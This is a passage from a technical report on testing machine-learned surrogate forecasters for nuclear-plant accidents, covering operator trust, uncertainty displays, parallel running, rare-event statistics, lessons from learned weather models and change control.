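Very little of the research on reliance involves people like reactor operators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, criticises the field's dependence on lay participants and online crowd workers. In seven of the studies, about a third, the researchers simulated the AI instead of building one. Simulation lets them control when the advice is wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real system.

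*Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 volunteers on a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setting closer to a control room. They had training in chemical engineering, and some knew about control-room work, but their mean age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support. One group worked without alarm rationalisation (cutting and ranking alarms so that the important ones stand out), and another had an AI decision-support system. Groups of this size can only detect large effects. If 50% of one group handled a fault correctly, about 87% of another group would have to do so for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably miss an improvement from 50% to 65%, even though a display that achieved it would be well worth having.

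Laboratory participants also face no real danger. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on automation and AI for possible use in nuclear plants, with chatbots mainly in mind. In some of the experiments they cite, people relied on automation more when the risk was higher, and in others they relied on it less. Higher risk sometimes made people more accurate but slower to check the automation's answers. Trials for severe accidents need realistic time pressure, because a crew in a real accident may check the surrogate's answers less, or more slowly, than it would in a calm trial.

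### Showing uncertainty to the crew

A crew may read the same forecast differently depending on how the display presents it. The director in the earlier example could see "120 minutes", "102 to 150 minutes" or "could be as soon as 102 minutes". Someone who sees only "120 minutes" may treat it as a deadline. "Could be as soon as 102 minutes" gives the number that matters for the decision but does not show how wide the range is.

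There is little evidence on which version leads to better decisions in a control room. Yamani and colleagues were still running experiments on colour-coded confidence levels when they published their review. They track eye movements as well as decisions, and have begun comparing students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display that lists several possible diagnoses with a confidence level for each, instead of a single answer. Operators can view the plant variables behind a diagnosis, check whether conditions justify starting the procedure for it, and see which sensors may be faulty and how much time is left before the reactor shuts down automatically. Cho and Lee based this layout on an analysis of how operators think through a fault. The paper covers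 only the design, so trials are still needed to test whether the display helps operators.

A well-designed display can still mislead if the number on it is wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested the 95% intervals of several learned models on unusual data. The intervals of a random forest, a common type of model, contained only 43% of the true values for points close to the training data and 4% for the points furthest away. Another model's intervals were still fairly narrow for the furthest points, but contained none of the true values. The paper therefore recommends showing how unfamiliar the current data are alongside the model's confidence. A trial should include a case in which the two disagree, since a crew may well look at the confidence and overlook the warning.

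### INL's "trust, but verify" approach

According to Walker and colleagues, nuclear plant staff do not base a decision on a single source of data and would probably reject a tool that required them to. INL's researchers therefore present a model's output as one more source and put the means of checking it on the same screen. They define "trust, but verify" as following the recommendation while also evaluating other information.

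The application diagnoses faults in the pumps that supply cooling water to a plant's condenser. Next to the diagnosis, it shows the current readings, their recent trends, the model's confidence, a warning for unfamiliar data and the variables that most influenced the diagnosis. In an earlier evaluation, participants were more likely to trust the model once they could check this other information.

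The INL team also demonstrated a simpler version of the tool at a 2023 conference and surveyed 32 people there. 27 of them agreed that it gave enough information for them to trust its recommendation. Only seven would trust it over their own conclusion, nine would not, and 16 were neutral. These are opinions after a demonstration, and probably few of the respondents were maintenance staff, the tool's intended users.

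Walker and colleagues then proposed an experiment in which participants would face 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without, and decide whether to carry out maintenance or delay it. The researchers would record accuracy and speed, but their main measure would be participants' confidence. They would treat higher confidence as a sign that the model improved decision-making. This inference is weak because a persuasive but wrong recommendation could also make people more confident. A trial of an accident surrogate would need to include deliberately wrong recommendations, and neither condition in this plan does.

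Maintenance decisions also leave more time for checking. In the worked example, a 15-minute check would leave 60 of the 75 spare minutes. A check helps only if its source doesn't share the surrogate's errors, so water-level readings or a hand-calculated heat balance may be better than MAAP or a second network. Observers could record which sources each crew consulted, and whether crews that consulted independent ones caught more of the wrong forecasts.

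### Running beside the existing tools

After the simulator trials, the plant can start parallel running, in which the surrogate makes live forecasts that nobody uses for decisions. This tests things that simulated data cannot, such as the plant's sensors, its data links and how long the surrogate takes to produce a forecast on a busy computer.

The developers first freeze the whole system, including the network, the input checks, the interval widths and the monitor's thresholds. The system then records every forecast in a log that the developers cannot edit, before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry needs the software version, the input readings, the assumed equipment states and actions, the forecast with its interval, whether the monitor accepted it, and the time the forecast was ready. The log must also include rejected forecasts and times when the program crashed, because omitting them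 would make the system look better than it is.

The US National Hurricane Center applies rules like these to its own forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that when forecasters issue a special update between regular forecasts, the original still counts in the scores. Forecasters release their 12:00 forecast at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main American physics model is not ready until about 16:00, so they shift the model's previous run to match the storm's current position and score that instead of the late one. A surrogate's forecast that arrives after the crew has had to act should likewise count as missing.

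The crew must not see the forecasts at this stage. If a forecast that the core will overheat leads them to inject water early, the core may not overheat, and the log will record a false alarm. This problem is unavoidable once the surrogate is in use, so developers have to rerun each forecast with the actions the crew took and compare the new forecast with what happened.

The plant should also write its stopping rules before the run starts. For example, the run might last 18 months or until 30 unplanned shutdowns have occurred across similar plants, whichever is later, but end early if the monitor accepts a forecast that misses a dangerous event. The plant shouldn't check the results every month and stop at the first good one, because a poor system will eventually have a good month by chance.

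### A year without a dangerous event

A surrogate that runs beside a reactor for a year and forecasts the next six hours every 15 minutes will produce 35,040 forecasts. If the core-exit temperature never crosses its limit and the surrogate never predicts that it will, all of those forecasts will be correct, but so would those of a program that always displayed "no crossing".

Developers can estimate how often the surrogate misses a crossing only if crossings occur, and none did. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

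| Crossings during the run, all forecast correctly | Miss rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

The quiet year does give some evidence about false alarms. Neighbouring forecasts overlap almost completely, so it's safer to count days than forecasts. With no false alarm in 365 days, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three a year in normal operation.

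Milder events can fill part of the gap. If each of 20 similar plants has an unplanned shutdown every two years, the group will have 29 in about three years. Those would test whether the surrogate can follow a fast change in pressure and temperature, but not whether it can forecast core damage. Developers can also feed simulated accidents into the live system to check that the software works from sensor to display, but they should count these as simulator tests and keep them out of the operational record.

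### Learned weather models in service

Weather services have the fullest record of using learned models in operation, because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn what happened. ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System into daily service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Both run alongside its physics-based system. NOAA, the US weather agency, introduced several learned global models in December 2025, one of which combines learned and physics-based forecasts. At launch, NOAA reported better long-range forecasts of hurricane tracks than its physics-based model produced, but worse forecasts of hurricane strength.

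The National Hurricane Center (NHC) introduced learned models in steps. *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, from the National Weather Service, describes how the centre tested the models with its partners before using any of them for operational decisions. During the 2025 season, the centre used a Google DeepMind hurricane model experimentally and had ECMWF's and NOAA's learned models available for evaluation. As forecasters gained experience, they began to consult the new models alongside the older ones, though people still write the official forecast.

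Before the season, such tests have to rely on past storms. Afterwards, the centre scores the forecasts it had in real time. It compares the forecast position of each storm, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, with a track that analysts reconstruct once the storm is over. If e_f is the forecast's error and e_b the error of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, the skill is

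s = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b.

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast had an average error of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and a skill of 52%, so the baseline's average error must have been about 42 nautical miles. At 120 hours, the official forecast's average error was 162 nautical miles. To compare models fairly, the centre uses only the cases that all of them forecast.

| Track forecasts in 2025 | Shorter range | Longer range |
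|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours | Not ahead of the official forecast at 96 and 120 hours |
| ECMWF's physics model, Atlantic | In the middle of the field from 12 to 72 hours | Close to DeepMind at 96 and 120 hours |
| DeepMind, eastern Pacific | No clear advantage at 12 to 36 hours | Particularly strong from 48 to 120 hours |

The Atlantic comparison leaves out the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts that year, but for only 13 named storms, so they amount to far fewer than 240 independent tests. The learned models forecast Hurricane Melissa well, and NOAA rated DeepMind's track for that storm as comparable to or slightly better than the official one. Hogsett similarly warns against judging a tool by that one success, and adds that the older models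 did better in other cases.

DeepMind's hurricane model has kept its lead into a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, the model had the lowest track errors of any public model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the official forecast in the Atlantic. The scores come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC.

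In the 2025 season, ECMWF's learned model forecast hurricane tracks better than its physics model did, but had practically no skill at forecasting wind strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster can use such a model for track and ignore it for strength, provided somebody has scored the two separately.

### Record-breaking weather

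Average scores include very few extremes, so researchers have tested extremes separately, with conflicting results. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the local record for 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. These are not independent events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, HRES, with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

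Across all weather in 2020, most of the learned models beat HRES on temperature and all of them beat it on wind, but HRES beat every learned model on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated the temperature when heat records occurred. The further the temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

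Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison was unfair because the learned models in that study were trained to minimise squared error, which teaches a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C and the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, which is below the record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 42 °C about half the time.

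Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which forecast a range of outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both with and without a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, on temperatures over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

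| Heat records in 2022 | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score at 72 hours | (reference) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records divided by expected number, at 72 hours | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles did best overall, but much of the physics ensemble's weakness could be corrected. After correction, it missed about as few records as the learned models but predicted too many of them. The learned models' advantage also shrank with lead time. For temperatures above the local 99th percentile, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at 120 hours.

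The choice of reference data made a surprising difference. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather at each moment, which contained 795,818 records. ERA5, an older reconstruction, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned models lost their clear lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. The team then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But half of the station records were still hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

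The objection about averages weakens Zhang and colleagues' result but does not refute it. They had also varied the temperature at which a forecast counts as predicting a record, which gives credit to a forecast that is too mild but rises on the right days, and HRES still did better than GraphCast. Wessel and colleagues cite other studies that found the opposite after statistical correction. Their own evidence covers one variable in one year, and they leave open whether learned models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. Zhang and Engelke, two of the original team, are now testing learned ensembles and told Physics World (2026) that they suspect similar limits.

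To someone using a forecast, what the screen shows matters more than why it is too low. A single learned forecast that averages over the possible outcomes will underestimate record-breaking weather, even if the network has learned the weather well. The MAAP surrogate has the same weakness because it is also trained on squared error and displays a single curve. If its inputs are consistent with the core either cooling or overheating, it will tend to forecast a temperature in between.

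### What carries over to plants and grids

Plants and grids can copy the weather services' methods more easily than they can gather comparable evidence. Scoring each variable and lead time separately, comparing tools on the same cases and including a simple baseline all work with any number of events. The dispute over record-breaking weather is also a reason for caution about parallel running in normal operation. In 2020, the learned models were more accurate than HRES on most days but less accurate on the days that broke records. Similarly, a surrogate that follows a plant closely through a quiet year could perform worst in an accident.

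Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models tended to err on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data, as the members of a surrogate ensemble do.

Weather forecasts are easier to judge than operators' forecasts because they don't change the weather. Grid operators reroute power and reactor crews start pumps because of what they expect to happen, so the recorded outcomes reflect both the quality of the forecast and the effect of the response.

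Parallel running provides more evidence about failures on power grids than in nuclear plants. Lines and generators on a large grid fail often enough for engineers to build a useful record within a few years by comparing the forecast flows after each failure with the measured ones. Widespread blackouts remain too rare for this. Nuclear plants have almost no accidents to learn from. Parallel running there can show that the software, sensors and false-alarm rate are acceptable, but evidence on severe accidents still has to come from experiments, simulator tests and trials with crews.

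### Change control

All this evidence applies to one version of the surrogate in one plant. When either changes, the owner has to work out which results still hold. A sensible default is to repeat every test unless somebody can explain in writing why the change could not affect the result.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | All rolling-forecast and rare-failure tests, interval calibration, monitor thresholds and any proofs about the network. A new period of parallel running. Operator trials if the forecasts now fail in different ways |
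| New or recalibrated sensor | Input checks, forecasts from realistic noisy readings, false-alarm rates and a short parallel run |
| Plant modification, such as a larger pump or a new trigger pressure for the spray | The simulator's model of the plant first, then the surrogate on new simulator runs. Retraining if it fails |
| New version of the simulator | Comparison of the simulator with experiments, then of the surrogate with the new simulator |
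| New monitor threshold | Failure rate and interval coverage among accepted forecasts, and the crew's ability to cope with the new number of rejections |
| New display or procedure | Operator trials under all four conditions |

Retraining requires the most checks because even a new random seed considerably changed the number of failures in the MAAP study. If developers rewrite only the software around an unchanged network, the earlier accuracy tests still apply as long as the old and new programs give identical outputs on a large set of inputs, including faulty ones.

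Results from weather forecasting suggest that even a sensor change can degrade a surrogate's predictions. Wessel and colleagues tested a version of the learned model GenCast trained on ERA5. It clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5, but came last of all the models when scored against ECMWF's operational data. The two datasets describe the same atmosphere with small systematic differences. A new thermocouple that reads 10 K higher than the old one could introduce a similar difference, which the surrogate would treat as a real change in the plant.

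Each major version also needs some new test scenarios, because developers will gradually have fitted the surrogate to the old ones. They should keep the old scenarios too, to check that the new version can still do what the old one could. If only the network changed, the plant can keep using the old version until the new one passes. After a change to the plant itself, the old version may no longer be valid, so the crew has to go back to the fallback during the tests.
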